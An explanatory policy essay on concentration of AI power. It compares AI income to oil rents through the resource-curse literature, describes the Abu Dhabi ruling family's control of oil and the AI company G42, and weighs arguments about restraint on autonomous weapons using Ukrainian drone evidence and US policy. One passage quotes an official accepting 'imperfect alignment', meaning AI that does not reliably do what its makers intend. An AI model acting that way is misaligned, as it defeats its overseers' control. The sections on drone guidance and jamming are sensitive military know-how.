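The leading AI model changes often, which is the best evidence against a coming monopoly. On 7 September 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 53 points on the index kept by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. By the end of the month Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Users can usually switch between them within days, so neither company can easily raise prices or impose unpopular conditions.

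Rivals can also build on open-weight models, whose developers publish the numerical parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run them. Epoch estimated in October 2025 that the best open models were about three months behind the best models of any kind. In September 2026 Xiaomi claimed a score of 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis index for an open model, compared with 58 for the leading model. Several of the strongest open models come from China, which has no more than about a tenth of the world's AI chips. A large share of computing capacity evidently helps, but a company can come close to matching the best models without it. Nobody can recall a model once others have copied it, so a government or company that wanted to cut off a user would have to withhold the hardware.

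Open models offer limited reassurance, because someone with a free copy of a large model still needs many chips to serve a city or run thousands of automated researchers, and will probably rent them from one of a few companies. OpenAI and Anthropic compete fiercely, yet both rent from the same small group of cloud suppliers. Their competition protects users against a bad model or a high price, but protects them less if a cloud company refuses to serve them or an export official refuses a licence.

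Also, a short lag between developers prevents exclusive access only while progress stays near its present speed. If automated research made progress ten times faster, a developer three months ahead would have a lead equal to two and a half years of progress at today's rate.

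## Oil wealth and democracy, and Abu Dhabi's move into computing

The warning about AI-enabled coups assumes that rulers behave better when they need other people's cooperation. Oil exporters offer a partial test, because a government funded by oil needs less from its public than one funded by taxes. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether this makes oil states less democratic. Some writers on AI now use those states to predict what will happen if machines come to generate most of a country's income. In Abu Dhabi, the ruling family already controls both a large oil company and a large AI company.

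### How oil income can free a ruler from the public

Economists call the income left after paying to produce a resource "rent". A barrel that costs $10 to produce and sells for $70 yields $60 of rent. A rentier state lives mainly on such income, usually paid by foreign buyers. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, credits Hussein Mahdavy with giving the term its present meaning in a 1970 study of Iran. Hazem Beblawi later added that few people in such a state produce the income, while most only help to distribute or spend it. Farm exports don't fit this definition, because the money goes to many private growers.

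A government with enough oil income can tax its people lightly or not at all. People who pay little tax have less reason to ask how the government spends its money. In early modern England and France, by contrast, demands for representation grew out of disputes over royal taxes. The government can also spend oil money on public jobs and subsidies, which people risk losing if they oppose it. Businesses and associations that depend on state money are less likely to become independent centres of opposition. If people protest anyway, the government can afford more soldiers and police.

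Ross adds that oil-based growth may make a country rich without producing the educated, specialised workers who in other countries had the skills to bargain with their rulers.

The link between taxes and democracy is the most doubtful of these steps. The political scientist John Waterbury, whom Ross quotes, found that heavy taxation in the Middle East had provoked revolts but seldom demands for democracy. Even if Waterbury is right, patronage and repression could still keep a ruler in office.

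### The dispute over the evidence

Ross tested the claim on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each state's democracy from 0 to 10 and estimated

democracy = a + b₁(oil) + b₂(minerals) + b₃ ln(income per person) + b₄(Muslim share of population) + b₅(membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries) + b₆(democracy five years earlier) + an effect for each year.

"Oil" here means exports of oil, gas and coal as a percentage of the economy, measured five years before the democracy score. The estimate for b₁ was −0.0346, which implies a loss of about 1.5 points on the democracy score in Kuwait or Nigeria, where these exports were worth about 45% of the economy. Exports of metals and ores had a similar effect, but farm exports did not.

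The data gave only modest support to the proposed mechanisms. When Ross added a measure of personal and company taxes, the estimated effect of oil fell by 17%. Adding government consumption reduced it by 7%, and adding military spending by 6%, so most of the effect remained unexplained. More seriously, a footnote reports that oil was no longer statistically significant when Ross allowed for permanent differences between countries, so that the model relied on changes within each one. Saudi Arabia differs from Sweden in many ways besides oil, and his main result may partly reflect such differences.

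Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, based their challenge on the possibility that bad government causes dependence on oil, for instance by driving away every other industry. They assembled data going back to 1800, controlled for each country's fixed characteristics and found no sign that resources hold back democracy. They also examined 53 resource-dependent countries one at a time. In eight, democracy tended to fall as resource income rose. In 19, the two rose together, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

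Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that most of those two centuries reveal little about oil. No country produced $100 of oil per person a year before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Foreign companies kept much of the profit until governments nationalised their oil industries or renegotiated contracts in the 1970s. By one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

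Using Haber and Menaldo's data, Andersen and Ross found that oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980. After 1980, other countries became democracies more than twice as often as oil producers, and five times as often when "oil producer" meant a country with at least $500 of oil per person. Andersen and Ross also criticised Haber and Menaldo's country-by-country analysis for lacking a control group. Many oil states became more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil changed much more.

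This reply is persuasive about the timing but less so about the cause, and Andersen and Ross concede that they cannot prove nationalisation was responsible. Many of the new democracies after 1980 were in Latin America and Eastern Europe, where dictatorships fell for reasons largely unrelated to oil, although the model includes a measure of how democracy spreads within a region. The size of the effect also depends on the year chosen for the break. A one-standard-deviation rise in oil income ($2,618 per person) lowers a country's score over five years by one point out of 100 if the break is in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is in 1984.

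The narrower claim that oil helps existing dictatorships survive has better support. Ross (2013) called the evidence for this robust in a later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*. Latin America may be an exception. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites research by Thad Dunning, who found that dictatorships there were more likely to become democracies if they had oil. Dunning's explanation is that oil income makes the rich less afraid that elected governments will tax them.

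Later studies have generally not found the same effect for other minerals, which is a reason not to extend the argument to gallium or rare earths. These give China leverage over foreign buyers but bring in little revenue compared with oil.

### Coal miners and oil workers

In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), the political theorist Timothy Mitchell looked at the work of producing and moving fuel, whereas scholars of the rentier state mostly study what governments do with oil money. Coal miners worked underground, where managers could barely supervise them, and their coal travelled along a few railway lines to factories and power stations that could not run without it. Miners, railwaymen and dockers could stop an economy by striking together. Mitchell argues that between the 1880s and the 1920s workers in Europe and North America used this power to win voting rights, pensions and better working conditions.

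Oil production needs fewer workers than coal mining, and they stay above ground, where managers can watch them. Pipelines and tankers carry the oil, and a tanker can change course if a strike closes a port. Mitchell argues that American planners encouraged Western Europe to switch from coal to oil after 1945 partly to weaken the miners' unions.

Oil workers have sometimes had the same power as miners. A strike by Iranian oil workers in late 1978 cut off most of the country's exports and helped bring down the Shah. The Soviet Union and China, meanwhile, mined enormous amounts of coal without becoming democracies. A fuel whose supply workers can interrupt probably helps democracy only where the government cannot stop them from organising.

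A data centre is more like an oil terminal than a coal mine because it needs few staff once it is running, and its operator can often move the work to another site. The officials who license chips and the managers of a few suppliers are best placed to interrupt the supply of computing.

### What Norway shows about earlier institutions

Norway's fuel exports were worth 13% of its economy in 1995, slightly more than Iran's share in 1983, yet Norway remained one of the world's most democratic countries. It had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, more than sixty years before it found oil. Its civil service was largely honest, and journalists watched what the government did with its oil money. Norway put its oil income into a national fund now worth more than $1.7 trillion, and the government normally spends only about what it expects the fund to earn. Norway also kept taxes high,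 so Norwegians still had reason to care how the government spent their money.

Norway was also fairly rich, which makes it hard to separate the effect of its institutions from that of its wealth. Ross's model predicts that oil has a small effect in any rich country. For a country of twenty million people that begins exporting $10 billion of oil a year, it predicts a loss of 0.93 points if income per person is $800, but only 0.16 if it is $8,000. In 2019, Masi and Ricciuti looked at institutions more directly and found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not.

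Good institutions can still fail, as Venezuela's did. The country had been a democracy for forty years when Hugo Chávez took office in 1999. He and his successor used the state oil company to pay for political support as they weakened the courts and the legislature.

### From oil income to AI income

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that AI could put many more governments in the position of an oil state. In their view, governments and companies invest in ordinary people because people earn them money and can threaten their hold on power. If AI did most work more cheaply, governments would get their revenue by taxing AI companies and the businesses that use AI. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but a government that no longer needed an educated workforce would have less reason to pay for them.

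Drago and Laine suggest a way to tell whether this is happening. Company taxes provided 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Rich countries are still far from the Saudi figure, but if taxes on AI companies approached it, Drago and Laine's prediction would be much more credible.

Oil-rich autocracies do not always leave their people poor. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes taxing the units of text that AI models process, is wrong to claim that most people in Oman and Saudi Arabia live in abject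 poverty. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the money when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones might no longer fear one.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. States have had to consider their citizens' interests partly because they need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Officials also have some discretion, as when judges interpret a harsh law mildly. If AI took over these roles one at a time, each change might make the government cheaper or more efficient while leaving it less dependent on its citizens. Competition would add pressure, since a country that kept people in these roles might fear losing ground to one that did not. Elections could continue while politicians relied on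 AI to draft laws and explain existing ones.

Pensioners are a good counterexample. Most no longer work or serve in the army, yet democracies spend heavily on them because they vote in large numbers. People can therefore lose economic value without losing political influence while elections still decide who governs. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners have working relatives and live under governments that still need human officials, so they do not show what would happen if nobody's work mattered. That situation has no precedent. By the paper's figures, American workers' share of national income has stayed near 60% for over a century.

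### Where the comparison with oil holds and where it fails

Like oil, AI needs a great deal of capital and few workers. A government that wanted revenue from AI could collect it from the handful of firms that own most of the chips, much as oil states collect theirs from a few fields.

Oil income and AI income differ mainly in who receives them. Andersen and Ross found the strongest evidence that oil harmed democracy after governments took control of oil profits, and little evidence before that, when foreign companies kept much of the money. AI income now goes mostly to private companies, so the United States would resemble a rentier state only if it taxed them very heavily or owned large parts of them. Its 9.9% stake in Intel is a small step toward state ownership. Private ownership is also dangerous because voters cannot remove a company's owners, but the oil studies do not measure that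 danger.

AI income is also less secure than oil income. Oil left in the ground keeps most of its value, while an AI model can lose its lead within months, so its developer has to keep spending on the next one. Many of the developer's customers also live in its own country. If AI left them without wages, companies would lose much of their market unless the government gave people money or firms traded mainly with one another, as Drago and Laine expect. AI could be worse than oil in one respect, because it could do the work of soldiers and officials. Oil money can only pay them, so even the richest oil ruler has needed people willing to obey.

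### Who controls Abu Dhabi's oil, funds and AI company

Abu Dhabi fits the comparison better than the United States does. It is the largest of the seven emirates in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and has more than nine-tenths of the country's oil. Its ruler, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's president. His close relatives chaired the main investment funds and the AI company as of 2025:

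| Resource | Main bodies | Who was in charge in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas | ADNOC, the state oil company | Sheikh Mohamed |
| Investment | Abu Dhabi Investment Authority; MGX, a technology fund | Sheikh Tahnoon, his brother and national security adviser |
| Investment | Mubadala | Sheikh Mansour, another brother |
| AI and data centres | G42 | Sheikh Tahnoon |
| Electricity | Ewec, Taqa and Masdar | managers of state-controlled companies |

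G42 also has outside shareholders, including Microsoft. But Mubadala owns part of G42, and the two founded MGX together, so the same family has interests on several sides of many deals. On 2 November 2026 ADNOC, G42 and OpenAI announced that ADNOC would use OpenAI's software to plan oil production and sales. The crown prince, Sheikh Mohamed's son, attended the signing, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Abu Dhabi investment firms also reached agreements with OpenAI on using AI in public administration.

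Residents have little say in any of this. Political parties are illegal. Rulers appoint half of the federal advisory council's 40 members and choose who may vote for the other half. The council cannot block a law. The UAE has no personal income tax. Foreigners, who make up roughly nine-tenths of the population, risk losing their residence permits if they protest.

The ruling family controlled oil and electricity long before the AI boom, and competition over AI gave it a reason to extend that control to computing power. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, now presents AI services as a possible export business, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). Revenue from these exports would closely fit Beblawi's definition of rentier income if foreign customers paid a state-linked company that employed few local people.

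### The campus and its electricity

In May 2025, Presidents Trump and Mohamed bin Zayed unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus near Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the first phase, of 1 gigawatt, as the largest such project outside the United States. This phase, Stargate UAE, is a joint project of G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

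At full load, one gigawatt of data centre capacity uses about 8.8 terawatt-hours a year, almost three times what all the UAE's data centres use now. The full campus would use about 44, a quarter of the country's current consumption, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). State companies are building some of the supply. Masdar and Ewec are combining 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels with batteries to provide one gigawatt around the clock from 2027, for $6.1 billion. Taqa and Ewec are building a one-gigawatt gas plant for data centres.

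In Abu Dhabi, state-backed bodies plan the power plants, the grid and much of the demand together, so a favoured project can avoid the long waits that American developers face. This also removes many of the chances outsiders would have to object. FERC suspended PJM's auction in the United States, but Abu Dhabi has no independent regulator that could suspend a plan against the ruler's wishes. Technology companies also depend on the state, because they cannot yet buy power directly from a solar or wind farm.

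War has disrupted the plan more than any domestic opponent could. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and Iran's military named Stargate as a target in a video the following month. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the UAE would replace the single campus with a network of smaller, better protected sites. According to The National, the new plan includes underground facilities, air defences and duplicate power and cooling. More sites need more grid connections, and spreading the chips across them can slow the training of large models.

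The first phase is still going ahead. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* quotes an executive at a state AI company as saying that work "never stopped", and describes the first 200 megawatts as nearly finished. The National, however, said in late October that it was unclear how far the work had progressed. Everything beyond the first gigawatt was still only planned.

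### American conditions on the chips

Abu Dhabi can pay for data centres and supply them with power, but it needs Washington's permission to import the best chips. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would allow the UAE up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. The White House said the UAE had promised to tighten its safeguards against diversion of American technology. The UAE also promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as its own.

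The approvals were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided it met security and reporting requirements. At roughly two kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server, these would use about 70 megawatts, or about a third of the capacity due to open first. To grow, G42 will therefore need more licences or will have to rely on chips that American companies import. Washington had already used this dependence to get G42 to agree to remove equipment made by China's Huawei, before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024.

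The licences restrain Abu Dhabi in the interests of the American government, which is mainly concerned about China, and do little for people living in the UAE. American officials may also have conflicts of interest. In 2025 MGX used a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company linked to the Trump family, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. That September, The New York Times reported that the deal had overlapped with the chip negotiations, but it found no evidence that either was explicitly offered in return for the other. Congress can investigate the American officials, but Abu Dhabi has no elected body that can investigate Sheikh Tahnoon.

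## Would restraint on autonomous weapons leave a state behind? The argument and the war in Ukraine

Autonomous weapons would reduce a ruler's need for obedient soldiers because, once activated, they select and attack targets without further human action. Governments that want them seldom mention this. They instead make the falling-behind argument, which is that rivals will build such weapons anyway, so a state that limits its own will lose military ground. In a January 2026 memo, quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He wrote that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what its makers intend.

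The argument needs four premises:

1. Autonomy gives a decisive military advantage.
2. Rivals will not hold back.
3. Nobody can detect a broken promise in time to respond.
4. A state that falls behind cannot catch up.

### When building is always the better choice

A small game shows when the conclusion follows. Two states each decide whether to build autonomous weapons without knowing what the other will do. Each gets 3 if both hold back. Each gets 1 if both build, since they then bear the cost and danger without gaining an edge. These are one state's payoffs:

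| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | 0 |
| State builds | 4 or 2 | 1 |

If building alone is worth 4, a state does better by building whatever its rival does: it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival builds. Both states therefore build and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, used that term for governments' position on military AI, according to The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026).

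If building alone is worth only 2, the best choice depends on the rival. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 3p on average and building is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so holding back is better when p is more than one half. If building alone is worth some other amount b below 3, holding back is better when p exceeds 1/(4 − b). That threshold is one third when b is 1 and two thirds when b is 2.5. Neither state wants a race in this version, but mutual mistrust could still lead them into one.

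The payoff for building alone is high if autonomous weapons do something that piloted ones cannot, and low if they often fail or the rival quickly copies them. The payoff for holding back alone might be 0.5 instead of 0 if other weapons let a restrained state defend itself fairly well. With b at 2, that change would lower the threshold for p from one half to one third.

The third and fourth premises matter because states choose more than once. Suppose that building alone is worth 4 a year to a state until its rival notices and builds too, after which each gets 1 a year. For a government that values each year at 90% of the year before, building secretly is better than restraint only if the rival takes more than ten years to notice. If building alone is worth 8 a year, four years of secrecy are enough to make it better. If the rival can never catch up, building secretly is better however soon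 the rival finds out.

### The race model and what it assumes

In their 2016 paper *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled how much safety competitors give up in a race to develop powerful AI. People often apply the same reasoning to weapons. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the model as one in which each competitor has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow competitors down, so the one with the highest c − s wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave everyone with nothing.

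In the original paper, if there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and a loser gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them. Suppose two competitors know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety level is s, the follower must cut its own safety below s − Δ. This is worthwhile if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, the average payoff from losing. The leader therefore has to keep its safety level at or below Δ/e to stay ahead. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the highest level it can choose is 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If each side considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster, e is 1 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%.

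In the model, the race has one winner and a disaster hurts everyone equally. Neither assumption fits autonomous weapons well. No single invention ends a competition over drones, and a drone that picks the wrong target mostly harms the people near it, who may be its owner's troops. An army that suffers from its own accidents has more reason to be careful than a competitor in the model does.

War between nuclear powers would be a disaster for both sides, but that prospect may not restrain them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), concludes that competitors race however large the catastrophe would be, if the benefit of coming first is great enough. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing also makes opponents more likely to race. In the small game, a state that visibly prepares to build lowers p,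 which helps make the second premise true.

### Why jamming favours automated guidance

Ukraine offers the best evidence on whether autonomy gives a decisive advantage. The most common strike weapon there is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small explosive-carrying aircraft that a pilot steers using video from its camera. The video and the pilot's commands travel by radio, which the defender can jam by transmitting noise. Jamming brings down at least half of FPV drones before they reach their targets, according to Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), which summarises reporting by David Hambling.

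Automated final guidance reduces the need for a radio link. The pilot flies toward the target and marks it on the screen. Software then tracks the target through the camera and steers the drone over the last 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*. At 100 kilometres an hour, this takes 4 to 36 seconds. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), one pilot described a 20-kilometre strike on what looked like a Russian tank and said his unit could not have hit it without this guidance.

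Drones with this guidance made up about 0.5% of Ukraine's drone purchases, or roughly 10,000, before a planned increase to half in 2025, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The article suggests that the increase would multiply killing power twelvefold, which seems too high. If Ukraine bought the same number of drones overall and the new ones were three to four times as likely to hit, hits would rise by a factor of 2 to 2.5. Trench Art, a site that covers the war, reports that short-range drones received the technology on a large scale in 2025 and longer-range, fixed-wing drones in 2026.

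Armies can also defeat jamming without autonomy. A fibre-optic drone unrolls a thin cable behind it, so there is no radio signal to jam and the pilot keeps control until impact. According to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026), such drones now make up 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, so it does not replace automated guidance everywhere. But an army that gave up automated guidance could still use fibre-optic drones to get past jamming over short distances.

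### How far to trust the hit rates

The published hit rates suggest a large improvement, though their quality varies:

| Origin of the figure | Without automated guidance | With automated guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian official, 2024 | 30–50%, as low as 10% for new pilots | about 80%, as a prediction |
| Kateryna Bondar, March 2025 | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| Drone developers, March 2025 | not given | 80% |

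The 2024 figures come from The Christian Science Monitor. Bondar, a former adviser to Ukraine's government, published hers in a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Her baseline hit rate is close to the official's figure for new pilots. An 80% hit rate is only 1.6 to 2.7 times as high as the 30–50% that most units achieve, well below the three- to fourfold gain in her report. The software may therefore help beginners more than skilled pilots, which still matters to an army that keeps losing experienced pilots.

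The 80% figure began as a prediction, and the developers who now claim to have achieved it have a commercial interest because they sell drones. The commander of the National Guard's Typhoon drone unit reported mixed results from the unit's own tests. Comparisons from the front can also mislead, because units may save their best drones for clear weather or easily recognisable targets.

A Ukrainian state trial in September 2026 produced better evidence. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving target from more than 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Companies passed if they hit the target at least twice in three attempts, and six of the seven did, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель*. This shows that the technology works, but three attempts are too few to estimate a hit rate well. A drone that hits 50% of the time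 would pass half of these tests, and one that hits 80% of the time would pass about 90% of them. The trial also used only one scenario, with a lightly armoured vehicle as the target, so it cannot show how well the software copes with smoke, decoys or a civilian car beside the target.

Officials also reported that AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold since the start of 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. The increase is good evidence that troops find the guidance useful, since they decide whether to use it on a mission. But the increase could be due as much to a larger supply of drones as to greater accuracy.

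### What operators still decide

In all these examples, a person chose the target before the software took over to carry out the attack. This makes the drone more like a guided missile than an autonomous weapon in the strict sense, which would choose the target itself. For example, an operator might send such a weapon to an area with instructions to find tanks, and the machine would choose which one to destroy.

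Some drones are becoming more autonomous. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes an operator guiding a drone to an area, where it searches for and identifies a target on its own. The expert expects operators to remain necessary into the medium term, because an error during a 200-kilometre flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians. Bondar said in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that no "killer robots" were yet in use in Ukraine.

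It is less clear whether Russia has gone further. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, which Bondar wrote with Matt Mande in 2026, says that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything on its own, though Russia's V2U has come closest. Later it says that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems". The two statements contradict each other, and the second is the one that supports the paper's call for the United States to move faster.

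Drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Most of those drones had human pilots, so the estimate is stronger evidence for the usefulness of cheap drones than for that of machines that choose targets. Much of Ukraine's advantage also comes from Delta, software that gives commanders a shared map and tracks each drone's location. Bondar and Mande argue that such software should count as an autonomous weapon once it can select and attack targets by itself. For now, Ukrainian commanders use Delta to make their own decisions faster.

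The war therefore supports a limited version of the first premise. Where jamming is heavy, an army without automated final guidance is at a serious disadvantage, at least beyond the range of cable-guided drones. There is little evidence so far that letting machines choose targets gives a decisive advantage over letting people choose them.

### Rivals, hidden software and catching up

The second premise has better support. Georgetown University researchers cited in Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* found that China's military is developing prototypes that can identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. A Russian diplomat said in a 2023 United Nations debate that Russia's priorities differed from those of countries concerned about human control. But the existence of prototypes does not show that such weapons are in service, and each government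 can cite the others' programmes to justify its own.

The third premise is the most convincing because the difference between a piloted drone and an autonomous one may be only software. An inspector could examine two identical aircraft without learning which can choose a target. Even someone who watched an attack might not know whether a pilot had approved it.

But this also weakens the fourth premise. If a software update can make a piloted drone autonomous, a state that holds back can keep the drones, develop the software and install it if a rival breaks its word. In Ukraine, each side has caught up with the other fairly quickly. Russian units adopted fibre-optic drones on a large scale before Ukrainian units did, and Russia is now building its own equivalent of Ukraine's Delta system.

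Bondar and Mande reply that armies also need experience. A force that uses autonomous weapons learns where they fail and how to train people to use them, and a software update can't supply that knowledge. They conclude that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". But they recommend that the United States experiment in its own exercises, which a state could do while forbidding the weapons in combat, so their argument supports research more than use.

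### What a ban, a limit or a duty of judgement would cost

"Restraint" can mean a ban on all autonomous weapons, limits on certain targets or uses, or a duty to keep a person's judgement in the decision to attack. Blanchard and Goussac (2025), in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, warn that the international debate can falsely appear to be a choice between negotiating a treaty and not negotiating one. The military cost depends heavily on which rule a state adopts and how it words the rule. These are rough estimates from the Ukrainian evidence:

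| Rule | What an army would lose | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ban that includes automated final guidance | 30 to 70 hits per hundred drones under heavy jamming | high |
| Ban only on machines that choose targets | searches after the radio link fails; some defences against fast missiles | low now, probably rising |
| No autonomous attacks on people | searches for infantry, though not for vehicles | low to moderate |
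| Human judgement before the final approach | some speed, and the time of the person deciding | low |
| Human control until impact | most uses of automated guidance | high, except for drones with a cable |

The range of 30 to 70 hits comes from subtracting the reported hit rates without guidance from those with guidance. It is probably too high, because it assumes that claims of up to 80% are accurate and leaves out fibre-optic drones.

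Defence against missiles is a special case because a person may have only seconds to react. A sensible ban would exempt the automatic guns that navies have used against incoming missiles for decades, because banning them could lead to more deaths without protecting many civilians.

A duty of judgement would still let an army save a lot of labour. Bondar and Mande count three to six people behind a single FPV strike, including a pilot for each drone, someone watching the sensors, an engineer and a commander who decides whether to attack. The duty requires an army to keep the commander, but software could replace most of the pilots. However, if one commander has to approve hundreds of targets an hour, approval becomes a formality. People also tend to stop checking a system that is usually reliable, which is called automation bias.

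### Limits without a ban: US policy

The United States has limited autonomous weapons without banning them since 2012, when the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that no international forum has agreed on a definition of these weapons. The directive's own definition covers weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The January 2023 version requires realistic testing and designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*.

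The word "appropriate" could cover both a commander who approves each target and one who approves only an area and a type of target before launch. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the update, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) explains that, for some weapons, the directive requires senior officials to review the project before formal development and again before troops receive the weapon. The United States has therefore tested how much a review requirement disadvantages it, but not how much a ban would.

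The directive is the department's own policy, so an administration can change it without a vote in Congress. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) uses the falling-behind argument, saying that competitors deploy autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight and that earlier administrations slowed American adoption. It also requires military AI to be reliable and controllable, and holds commanders accountable for protecting civil liberties.

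Congress has mostly asked for information and safeguards. Section 1061 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 deals with notifying Congress when the Pentagon waives the directive, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. A Senate committee went further in its bill for 2027, which would write human judgement and responsibility into law. In the same bill, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new weapons, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

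The Pentagon has devoted far more effort to acquiring these weapons than to overseeing them. Its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the budget request for 2027 was about $54 billion, according to Bondar and Mande. In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. It was still a concept in October, and the plan is to prepare for it by October 2027 (Greenberg Traurig, *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, 2026). An internal memo set further deadlines at the end of November (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

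Meanwhile, the division that manages education on responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, surveyed officials from ten military AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the projects operationally, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the systems after deployment. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports these findings, which concern a separate set of voluntary principles and only ten of more than 300 projects. A careful team should also be identifying risks. But without monitoring, the Pentagon could not tell whether its weapons were becoming less reliable as the enemy adapted.

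### Unreliable weapons are a disadvantage too

People who argue that restraint would leave a state behind consider the risk of having too few autonomous weapons but often omit the risk of having bad ones. Senator Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth that a hasty revision of the directive could endanger American troops and allies. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the original directive listed possible causes of failure, including coding errors, lost communications and enemy cyberattacks. An enemy who learned what made one weapon fail could exploit the same flaw in every copy.

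Choosing a target is harder than following one that a person has chosen, because most things in a landscape are not targets. Suppose an area contains 100 vehicles, five of them military, and a system recognises 95% of the military vehicles but mistakes 5% of the civilian ones for military. On average it will select 4.75 of each, so half its targets will be civilian. A pilot who uses the same software only to follow a vehicle already identified as a tank avoids most of this problem.

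Defenders answer that every new weapon has faults and that armies find them through use. Hegseth accepts some imperfection in order to move faster. This argument is more persuasive for a country already fighting for survival, such as Ukraine, than for the United States, which usually has time to test its weapons before a war. Unreliability is a reason to build and test weapons carefully, but it is not by itself a reason to forgo them.

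### Escalation at machine speed

Autonomous weapons could also start or widen a war that neither government wanted. If two navies patrol near each other with drones that return fire automatically, a false alarm could lead to an exchange of fire before any officer has checked what happened, and each side would see only the other's attack. Requiring a person to approve the first shot would slow this down, but each navy might fear losing its ships while it waited for approval.

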